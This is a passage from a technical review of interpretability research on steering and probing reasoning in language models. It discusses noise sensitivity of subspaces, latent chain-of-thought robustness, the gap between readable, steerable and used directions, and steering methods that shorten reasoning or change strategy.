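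The exponent doesn't measure how sensitive a direction is, because the calculation divides each push by that direction's own threshold. Principal components may be very sensitive. Their exponent of about 2 means only that they have no special status in the model compared with their mixtures. This weakens the case for treating each principal component as a separate unit of reasoning, though steering within the subspace could still work.

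Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that a high exponent does not prove that a direction is a feature. In early searches for directions with high exponents, they found some that did not behave like features. Later layers might also be returning activations to a curved surface rather than correcting individual features. The test used prompts of only five tokens, so it doesn't show how this works during reasoning.

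### Four dimensions against thousands

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares disturbances to parts of the residual stream that differ greatly in size. The method removes the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict, then runs PCA on what remains across a set of prompts. The leading components, with an effective dimension of about four, form a small part that Guda treats as close to the prediction. A further group of components comes next, leaving thousands of dimensions.

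Guda disturbed an early layer once in each of ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and measured the change in next-token probabilities in nats, where zero means no change. Randomly rotating the four-dimensional part changed the probabilities by 0.052 nats. Halving the magnitude of the remaining part, which has thousands of dimensions, changed them by 0.047 nats.

Rotating roughly four dimensions changed the output as much as halving the thousands of leftover dimensions, but these are different kinds of disturbance. The leftover dimensions probably hold most of the activation's length, so halving them is close to halving the whole activation, and the rescaling before the next layer largely undoes that. When Guda scrambled the direction of the leftover part but kept its length, the output changed by 2.8 nats.

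Together, the thousands of other dimensions affect the output much more than the four do, but the four have more influence per dimension. Dividing each total effect by the number of dimensions gives about 0.013 nats for each of the four and 0.0007 for each of 4,000 others, although the effects of individual dimensions need not add up to the total.

The models also recovered from the small rotation, which turned the four-dimensional part by about 102 degrees. In the seven models that use all their weights for every token, that part was back within 2 degrees of its usual direction by the second-to-last layer. The models may have corrected the disturbance, or the large amount that later layers add to the residual stream may have outweighed it.

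Guda repeated the rotation at every generated token, about 70 percent of the way through the model, to limit recovery. When the prompts were story openings, rotating the 12 leading dimensions changed the first token in 64 percent of cases. In 42 percent, the model produced a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. Rotating 12 random dimensions changed the kind of response in only 1.5 percent.

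That control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the disturbance. Twelve random dimensions hold very little of an activation, so rotating them barely changes it. The result shows that the leading dimensions matter to the response, but not whether they are more sensitive to noise of a given size.

### Noise in written and latent reasoning

Two studies added noise during reasoning, and their results seem at first to disagree. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) tested GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on GSM8K. With written reasoning, accuracy held until the noise reached a threshold, then dropped sharply. Latent reasoning with Coconut got steadily worse from the smallest amounts of noise.

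Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added noise to the last reasoning token and found that accuracy fell most for written reasoning. The table gives accuracy without and with noise for some of their models.

| Model and method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written | 43.6% → 0.1% | 81.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 34.1% → 3.8% | 97.8% → 89.0% |
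| Llama 3.2 1B, written | 61.7% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |

The latent method CoLaR trains each hidden state to match a compressed stretch of written reasoning, so it supervises these states more closely than Coconut or CODI does.

Zou and colleagues explain their result by the choice of tokens. If noise is too small to change which token scores highest, the model writes the same token as before, and the next step starts clean. A latent step has no such reset and passes the noise on. Suppose each step can stretch a difference by at most a factor L. After six steps, the expected squared error is at most

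(1 − L¹²)/(1 − L²)

times the squared noise added at one step. That comes to 1.3 for L = 0.5, and 103 for L = 1.5. The theorem presents this as the exact error, but the proof gives only an upper limit. Whether noise really builds up depends on how much the steps stretch it.

The reset also depends on where the noise goes. In the written model, Zou and colleagues added noise after the last layer, just before the model scores its next token, where it can only affect which token is chosen. Noise at an earlier layer would also reach later tokens through attention, even if the chosen token stayed the same. In the latent model, they added noise at every step to the state that becomes the next input. The test was therefore much milder for written reasoning.

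Cui and colleagues added much stronger noise at the input, using vectors roughly 100 times as long as the latent embeddings, far beyond any threshold. The noise affected only one token, however, so the model could still read the earlier written steps. ProsQA questions offer two choices, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced a usable answer. Coconut has a marker between its last latent step and its answer, which may have given it an undisturbed token to continue from.

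Most of the accuracy that the latent methods kept under noise probably came from shortcuts. With no latent steps, the Llama version of CODI still solved around 30 percent of GSM8K problems, close to its 27.5 percent under noise. CoLaR fell to almost zero on GSM8K and about 50 percent on ProsQA without latent steps, also close to its scores under noise. The noise seems to have destroyed whatever the latent steps contributed and left only what the model could work out from the question.

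Both studies tested Coconut on GPT-2 and found that noise badly damaged its accuracy on GSM8K but had much less effect on ProsQA. Their results on written reasoning differ, but the size and placement of the noise were completely different. A fair comparison would add noise of the same relative size at the same layer and at every step, and would report how well each latent model does without its latent steps. Neither study aimed noise at a particular subspace, so we don't know whether a few directions account for the damage.

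### Sensitive to noise, steady under rewording

In ordinary use, a model is more likely to be given a reworded prompt than to have random noise added to its activations. Tang and colleagues measured how changes to the prompt move the activation in Llama-3-8B. They wrote the same examples as symbols, as questions and answers, and as ordinary sentences. Separately, they replaced the examples' answers with random words. The table shows the cosine similarity between activations before and after each change.

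| Change to the prompt | Task subspace | Whole activation | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different format | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Random answers in the examples | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Grouping activations by relation gave a clustering score of 0.41 in the task subspace and 0.11 in the whole activation, where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means no grouping. Grouping by format scored about zero in the subspace. These scores suggest that the similarities inside the subspace aren't high just because all activations share a large component there. Some of the stability under rewording follows from how the researchers chose the directions, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the answers the directions were fitted to.

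Other changes do affect the part of the activation inside the subspace. Replacing relevant examples with irrelevant ones turned that part away from the correct answer, and accuracy fell along with it. The correlation between the two was 0.79.

On this evidence, models are sensitive to changes within a task subspace, but some common disturbances hardly reach it. Steering does, because steering vectors are meant to push along the directions that matter. Little random noise falls within a small subspace, but that doesn't protect the subspace from a steering vector with the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. Projecting the vector onto the subspace removes errors that probably did little harm and leaves the ones most likely to change the answer.

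## Does a direction that predicts or steers reasoning explain it?

A direction can predict or steer a model's reasoning without explaining it. Researchers make three claims about directions. A direction is readable if a probe can predict some property of the reasoning from it. It gives control if changing the activation along it changes what the model does. The model uses it if, in ordinary runs, earlier layers write the property along that direction and later layers act on it. Experiments have shown that these three don't always occur together, and a direction is part of an explanation only if the model uses it. The best evidence for use comes from tasks with one-word answers rather than long chains of thought.

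### Three claims in a three-unit network

Makelov and colleagues describe a tiny network in which the claims come apart. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, but the three hidden values contribute very differently.

| Direction | Readable? | Gives control? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes, it equals x | No, its weight is 0 | No |
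| h₂ | No, it is always 0 | Yes, adding 1 raises the output by 2 | No |
| h₃ | Yes, it equals x | Yes, adding 1 raises the output by 1 | Yes |

Probing tests the first column and steering tests the second. Passing both tests doesn't show that the network uses a direction, because a mixture of h₁ and h₂ passes both and the network doesn't use it.

### Knowing that a search has gone wrong

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents being on the right track. Their task, ChainSearch, gives a model six numbers and a target to reach by arithmetic. The model writes out every attempt, with a BACK token whenever it abandons a branch and returns to an earlier state. For example, when the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, a model that starts with 6 × 75 = 450 cannot reach 425 with the remaining numbers.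 If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can then subtract 75 to reach 425.

A program can check every continuation, so each state has an exact label for whether the target is still reachable. Nwadike and colleagues also labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, and it solved 71 percent of problems. The model was small enough for them to probe every attention head, MLP and layer.

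Probes could detect both properties. When predicting whether the final answer was correct, they reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution, with lower scores earlier that were still above chance. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At the end, however, the probe is scoring a nearly finished solution, and there is little reasoning left to steer.

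The researchers built steering vectors from the probes' weights, from differences in means, and by direct optimisation, which trains a vector to make a correct final expression more likely. They then solved held-out problems with and without steering. In the tests on attention heads, the best results out of 256 problems were as follows:

- difference in means corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4;
- direct optimisation corrected 5 and spoiled 3.

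Steering all 22 heads with the probe vectors corrected 3 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. The model presumably gets around 75 of 256 problems wrong, so steering could have corrected many more. With so few changed answers, a single test could miss a gain of 2 percentage points. However, Nwadike and colleagues ran 236 conditions, varying the location, strength, sign and timing of steering, and found no consistent benefit. More frequent steering mainly made more correct answers wrong.

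One reason may be that recognising a dead end doesn't show which move would have been better. Pushing the activation towards "on track" could even lower accuracy if it makes the model continue from a dead end. Failure to improve accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. A better test would be whether the push makes the model write BACK less often at dead ends. Steering did change how often the model backtracked, but with no common pattern across conditions.

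Direct optimisation is also a weaker test of whether steering can improve the search than it sounds, because its vector was trained to improve the final expression after a solution that the model had already written. If that solution never found the target, the vector would have had to supply the missing search. The vectors that improved mathematical performance in larger models were trained by reinforcement learning on whole solutions, or by copying a better model token by token. Those models may also have had unused ability that a vector could bring out. ChainSearch shows that a readable signal need not give useful control, but it does not rule out a vector that improves the search.

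### Medical errors that steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on medical exam questions. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model gets the same question right in at least six of ten sampled solutions. These errors look like good targets for steering because the model can evidently answer the question.

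A probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct solutions with up to 81.5 percent accuracy. It distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with only 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always choosing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, including subspaces of 1, 3 and 5 dimensions in case a single direction was too restrictive. The table shows the main results and two other kinds of intervention.

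| Intervention | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add a vector specific to the type of error | −0.2 |
| Steer in an error-specific subspace of 1, 3 or 5 dimensions | about 0 |
| Steer in a general correctness subspace of 1, 3 or 5 dimensions | −2.6 to −6.2 |
| Add the vector that all error types share | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
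| Apply a small trained nonlinear network | +2.8 |

In the conditions that Liu examined more closely, these interventions changed 38 to 56 percent of answers, and a refusal vector added with the same code worked as expected. So the directions gave control over the answers, but not the kind of control that their labels describe.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88 percent of it lies along the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. Liu also acknowledges that the overthinking direction may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning. The harm from removing it fits both accounts. The harm might also reflect how much of the activation is removed, since a difference in means usually holds more of an activation than a random direction does. Removing directions of equal variance would be a fairer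 control.

Liu computed the main vectors from the last token of finished responses. A probe at that point reached 71.6 percent, but one at the end of the question reached only 54.4. The signal appears mostly as the model writes, so it may reflect an error without having caused it. Steering with vectors from the end of the question didn't help either. The nonlinear network corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, which suggests that an adjustment tailored to each activation can do a little better than a fixed one.

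A correctness probe was still useful without controlling the model's reasoning. When Liu used one to skip the 40 percent of answers it scored lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

Control has its own gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector. For a small push of strength α along v, the output scores change by approximately

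αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer identically. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

In the three-unit network, J is (0, 2, 1). The vectors (0, 0, 1), (7, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0) each raise the output by 1, although the first and third are at right angles to each other. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which of the three vectors the network uses.

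A language model may have no direction v₀ with zero effect on its output. It computes tens of thousands of output scores from a few thousand activation entries, so such a direction need not exist. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would need to have zero effect for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues checked GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 and found no subspace to which all the later attention heads are insensitive. The argument therefore holds only approximately, for directions that have little effect on later layers.

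Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from the activations instead of from J. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they count 57 to 63 directions with appreciable variance out of 4,096, and treat the others as inert. However, they used only 200 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 199 directions. Low variance also doesn't imply a small effect, as h₂ shows.

Their main experiment used that model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed difference-in-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, then added a random vector at right angles to each. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting text. The average difference between steering with the original and altered vectors was 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, negligible by a common convention. But the added vectors had length 1, and the formula for the original vectors doesn't fix their length, so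 the added vectors may have been small by comparison.

A second experiment matched the lengths and measured the model's next-token scores. The added vector shifted the scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector did, so it clearly affected the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles changes the activation by √2 times that length. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is about what they found in Qwen. Only the Llama results suggest that the added directions matter less than the steering vector.

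They also compared each vector with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but gave similar sentiment scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the opposite vector would have been equally valid. Similar scores are weak evidence that the two vectors are equivalent unless both changed sentiment substantially compared with no steering.

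These experiments support a modest version of the claim, that different steering vectors can produce text with similar trait scores. The evidence is better for reasoning, where sets of trained vectors at right angles to one another all improved accuracy. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence a behaviour, but not which direction the model normally relies on.

### The interpretability illusion

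Patching seems to avoid part of this problem, because it uses values from real runs instead of an arbitrary push. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a subspace can mislead as well. Run the three-unit network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). The result is

h = (3, 2, 1), output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The patch makes the network answer as if its input had been 5, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂. The two runs differ in h₁, which has no effect on the output. Patching along a mixture of h₁ and h₂ turns that difference into a change in h₂, which does affect the output but never varies in ordinary runs.

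Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass later heads the position of the name to avoid, and that the layer-8 MLP contributes little. The team nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction that would carry this information, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

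| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction, minus its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect its output. Most of the trained direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, and patching the whole MLP had no such effect. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect remained after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the three most important later heads.

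Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this is not an illusion. They reason that natural activations usually vary along some directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may well include some of that variation. They also point out that patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer in only about 4 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent for a direction in the residual stream, and they interpret the 4 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a 47 percent shift large for one component, since models often spread a signal over several.

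Wu and colleagues also show that h₃, the direction the three-unit network really uses, fails the test for illusions. Removing the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. But subspace patching requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length moves the output to 5. Rescaling therefore makes h₃ pass, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make h₃ do worse. The illusory direction passes too, because a network with one output has only one direction left after removing everything that doesn't affect the output. So the example is too small to show whether the test works in a language model.

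Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction fitted to a single pair may only insert the desired answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, since it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Most steering of reasoning acts on the residual stream, where this illusion is less likely. At any one token, earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, so the real signal can't bypass the patch as it bypassed the MLP.

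### Right answer, wrong mechanism

A patch or a steering vector in the residual stream can still create an activation that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They found that difference-in-means patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search also produce abnormal activations. These are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they undermine an explanation if they trigger a computation that the model doesn't normally perform.

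To test whether researchers could tell these cases apart, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways respond only to values beyond those the benchmark prompts produce, so the models behave normally on those prompts. Switching a pathway off shows whether a successful intervention depended on it.

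Trained interventions often worked through the hidden pathways. On a task that asks for "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of the successes of distributed alignment search relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways involved individual neurons leaving their normal range. Distance from normal activations was worse than chance at identifying these cases, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 on this task.

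Liu and Chen's test holds every later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then checks whether the decision stays the same. The test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range (AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00), but was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions failed the test, though the test could miss unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a search barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal still found interventions that worked, and about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Both tasks require only one word of output, whereas steering a long solution repeatedly, and more strongly, creates more chances for the model's activity to leave its normal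 range.

### Patterns in latent reasoning

Latent reasoning makes these problems worse, because there are no written steps to compare with an internal pattern. Earlier researchers reported that Coconut's latent states seemed to represent several branches of ProsQA's logic puzzles and then narrow them down, and that CODI's latent states seemed to hold intermediate results in arithmetic. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses GPT-2 small to test both patterns against matched controls.

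The main control replaces Coconut's fed-back hidden states with learned tokens but keeps the same staged training. It has no recurrence, so it can't carry out the proposed search from one latent state to the next, yet it showed the same narrowing pattern. A Coconut variant with recurrence but a disrupted training order showed the reverse. On arithmetic, the model without recurrence had more readable intermediate results than CODI but solved 26.4 percent of problems, compared with CODI's 41.8 percent.

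The researchers then tested for causal effects. Removing the latent steps cut CODI's arithmetic accuracy to 25.6 percent and left its ProsQA accuracy unchanged. The results for Coconut were similar. For the Coconut variant with the disrupted training order, removing the latent steps raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. The researchers also ran each model on a different problem and restored the latent states from the original one. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent states together brought Coconut and CODI closer to their original answers than restoring the prompt positions did. Restoring the latent states had no effect on ProsQA.

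To find which directions in a latent state influence the answer, one experiment computed how the error on the correct answer changes with each entry of the state, and kept the directions that held 95 percent of this gradient's squared length. Removing that subspace lowered arithmetic accuracy, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. Amplification was less informative, because scaling up a random subspace changed about as many arithmetic answers as scaling up the chosen one. Strong amplification can evidently disrupt a model along almost any direction, so removal is the better test of which directions the model uses.

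The influential subspace stayed much the same between latent steps on ProsQA, where it mattered little, but rotated between steps on arithmetic, most of all in CODI. A subspace that explains one step of a calculation may therefore not explain the next. The method selects directions for their effect on the answer, so it identifies which directions are influential without showing what they represent.

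### The case for directions

Defenders of this research can accept all these failures and reply that better experiments are the remedy. For example, Makelov and colleagues found a residual-stream direction by training, then computed a second direction, without training, from the attention heads thought to read the signal. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads thought to write the signal also wrote along the trained direction, and patching along it switched the model's answer in 75 percent of cases on new sentences. Similarly, patching a task subspace in Llama-3-8B changed which relation the model answered with, while patching random or unrelated subspaces did not.

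Non-uniqueness also does less damage to subspaces than to single vectors. Tang and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which every task depends on the same subspace. Let the columns of U span the subspace, let βₜ be the weights for task t, and let Λ be the covariance of the inputs x. The average of each input times its answer y is then

average of xy for task t = ΛUβₜ

Multiplying by the inverse of Λ leaves Uβₜ, one vector in the subspace for each task. If the tasks are varied enough, these vectors span the whole subspace. They don't determine which axes are the right ones, and averaging the vectors over the tasks can cancel them out. So researchers may be able to identify a subspace even when no single direction in it has a privileged meaning. However, the proof concerns how answers depend on inputs, and a language model's later layers are not linear.

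Another argument is that a direction that recurs is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. Vectors copied from differently trained teachers were similar for the same task, and a backtracking vector from a base model worked in the reasoning model trained from it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions for proving that two sparse autoencoders recover the same concepts. One condition is that no two concepts always occur together. Reasoning may often violate it, since expressing doubt and rechecking tend to occur together. Recurrence is also stronger evidence that a direction can be read from networks than that they use it. If many networks learned a copy of x that had no effect on their outputs, like h₁, probes would find it in all of them.

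Correct predictions on new tasks are stronger evidence that a direction explains reasoning. Wu and colleagues insist on testing a direction with examples that were not used to find it. In their earlier work on Alpaca, an instruction-following model, patching produced the predicted answer about 85 percent of the time on a simple reasoning task, even in unfamiliar settings. A direction that only inserts an answer should not transfer like this, though one that triggers an unusual pathway might.

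### Controls that would justify an explanation

Suppose someone claims that a subspace tells a model its current line is a dead end. The following results together would justify saying that the subspace explains why the model backtracks:

1. In unsteered runs on new problems, the subspace distinguishes dead ends from promising states before the model writes "Wait" or BACK, and still does so among states of equal difficulty and position.
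2. Swapping only that part of the activation between a dead end and a promising state, at its natural size, changes whether the model backtracks.
3. The same swap has little effect in random subspaces, subspaces of equal variance, and subspaces that encode something else, such as topic.
4. Replacing the subspace's content with its average stops the model from backtracking at dead ends but leaves its arithmetic intact.
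5. Identified components write the signal and others read it, and the effect survives when later neurons are held within their normal range.
6. The subspace predicts what the model will do on a task that played no part in finding it.

Results 1 to 3 would show that backtracking can be read from the subspace and controlled specifically through it. Result 4 tests whether the model needs the subspace to backtrack, but a failure would not be decisive because another mechanism might take over. Result 5 would be the most direct evidence that the model uses the subspace. Even all six results together would not show that the subspace is the only cause of backtracking.

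None of the directions for backtracking, length or correctness discussed so far has passed all six tests. ChainSearch would be a good place to try all six, because it supplies exact labels and the model is small enough to test every component. In the earlier example, the states after 6 × 75 and 10 × 50 come from the same point in the same problem, but only one of them can reach 425. If a subspace carries the model's estimate of whether it can reach the target, swapping the activations in that subspace between the two states should make the model abandon the promising state and continue from the dead end.

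## What does finer control over reasoning paths buy?

The main benefit of finer control is shorter reasoning. Steering has shortened solutions by about a third in models of up to 235 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy on easy problems but a clear loss on hard ones. Controlling a model's strategy or next step also corrects some wrong answers, but the evidence comes from two methods, tested on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. For many other kinds of control, an instruction in the prompt takes less effort and works better.

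### Editing an explanation to cut rechecking

Vectors for single behaviours already shorten reasoning, but researchers need many labelled examples to compute them. Vitenko builds a vector from edited text instead, in *VERS* (2026). The method relies on a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models. One writes a text explanation of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the text. Vitenko trained the pair on activations from Qwen3-1.7B, using about 900,000 positions in ordinary text, and then built one vector:

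1. Take a correct solution to one competition problem and find 35 paragraph breaks that come just before a word of doubt, such as "Wait".
2. Have the first model explain the activation at each break. The last paragraph of the explanation predicts what comes next.
3. Replace that paragraph with a fixed text predicting that the derivation continues.
4. Have the second model rebuild the activation from the original and the edited explanation, subtract, and average the 35 differences.

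As the model writes a new solution, VERS adds this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. In the 1.7B model, the added vector has the same norm as the activation.

Single edits had roughly the intended effect. At breaks just before "Wait", 96.5 percent of continuations normally began with doubt. Weak steering with a vector from the edited explanation lowered this to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1 percent. But a fixed vector built from the opposite edit, which predicts doubt, did not make the model doubt more. Vitenko also did not test whether hand-written texts, given directly to the second model, would work as well. So the method is a convenient way to specify a vector, but its success doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

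VERS shortened reasoning more than an instruction to solve concisely, but it lost more accuracy. On the full GSM8K test, VERS used 45.8 percent fewer tokens and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while the instruction used 34.9 percent fewer and lost almost no accuracy. On MATH-500, VERS used 31.3 percent fewer tokens and lost 3.1 points, while the instruction used 23.9 percent fewer and lost 1.8 points. On 400 other MATH problems, VERS at half strength used 29.8 percent fewer tokens, compared with 18.6 percent for SEAL, and the two lost similar amounts of accuracy.

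The same vector also worked in larger Qwen3 models after Vitenko fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to theirs. On those 400 problems, it cut token use by 30 to 35 percent in models of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. However, these models solve about 98 percent or more of such problems, so they could skip many checks with little loss of accuracy. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

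An ideal method would remove only the useless checks. In 1,000 ordinary solutions by the 1.7B model, 1.8 percent of doubt episodes changed a wrong provisional answer into a right one. Another 41 percent left a right answer unchanged, and most of the rest left a wrong answer wrong. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. Yet when Vitenko switched off the steering wherever the probe predicted a useful check, the model kept no more accuracy than when the steering skipped the same share of breaks at random. Using the probe also saved fewer tokens, 20.1 percent against 29.5 percent for random skipping.

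Useful checks are so rare that most of the gate's flags must be false alarms. A probe with that AUROC might flag three quarters of the useful checks and a quarter of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, the gate would then spare about 14 useful ones and 245 others. These false alarms explain the smaller saving, but not why accuracy failed to recover. Steering may change the activations that the probe uses, or the lost accuracy may have little to do with lost checks.

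The shorter, steered solutions were about as readable as the unsteered ones. A language model that was not told which method had produced each solution accepted 83.5 percent of correct steered solutions to MATH-500 as worked examples for a student, compared with 85.0 percent of correct unsteered ones. The gap was larger on the 40 hardest problems, where it accepted 67.5 percent of steered solutions and 75.0 percent of unsteered ones.

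Steered solutions can also serve as training data. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the model's own shortest correct steered solutions. The fine-tuned model wrote 33 percent fewer tokens without steering and scored 0.9 points lower. Fine-tuning on the shortest unsteered solutions instead saved almost no tokens.

### One feature for each strategy

VERS turns one behaviour down. Choosing among several strategies requires a separate direction for each, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers and sets all but the largest few to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

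h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each f is a fixed direction called a feature, and z is that feature's strength in this activation. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

Fang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the logical subspace) trained SAEs on the last layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each SAE has 65,536 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Their method, SAE-Steering, looks for features that induce one of five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result in another way, and trying out a hypothesis. It does so in two stages:

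1. Multiply each feature by the unembedding matrix and list the ten tokens it promotes most. Keep the feature if at least two of them are keywords for the strategy, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking. This left 143 features in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen.
2. Add each remaining feature at every token while the model continues 50 unfinished solutions, and have GPT-4o judge whether the strategy appears more often than without steering. Keep the feature that succeeds most often.

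The second stage is necessary because only 61 and 52 percent of the features from the first stage could induce a strategy. Choosing features by how active they are on reasoning words instead gave only 33 and 27 percent. Here too, a readable direction often gives no control.

The table shows how often a panel of three language models judged that the intended strategy was used more after an intervention, averaged over both steered models and all five strategies.

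| Intervention | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of the keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Insert an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
| Add a steering vector from labelled passages | 62% | 72% |
| Add an SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The advantage over ordinary vectors varies by strategy. In the Llama model on AIME, verification rose from 48 to 76 percent, but backtracking only from 67 to 69. The score counts only the intended strategy, so a feature that made the model use all five strategies more often would look successful. To show that the features separate the strategies, an evaluation would also have to count the other four.

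Fang and colleagues argue that the features hold more than keywords, because adding them works much better than raising the keywords' scores. The choice of layer weakens this argument, because adding a feature after the last layer makes a nearly fixed change to each token's score. The comparison may therefore show only that adjusting the whole vocabulary works better than boosting four or five words. But features from somewhat earlier layers of Qwen also gave good control, and those act through later computation.

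### Rescuing a wrong solution

To test whether changing the strategy leads to better solutions, Fang and colleagues collected wrong solutions, added "wait" to restart the reasoning, and steered what followed. A small trained network, the router, chose one of 15 features (three per strategy) to suit each solution. Training the router took a lot of compute because it required 120 continuations for every wrong solution in its training set. The steering itself slowed generation by 8.5 percent.

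The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method corrected.

| Model and benchmark | "Wait" alone | Steering vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

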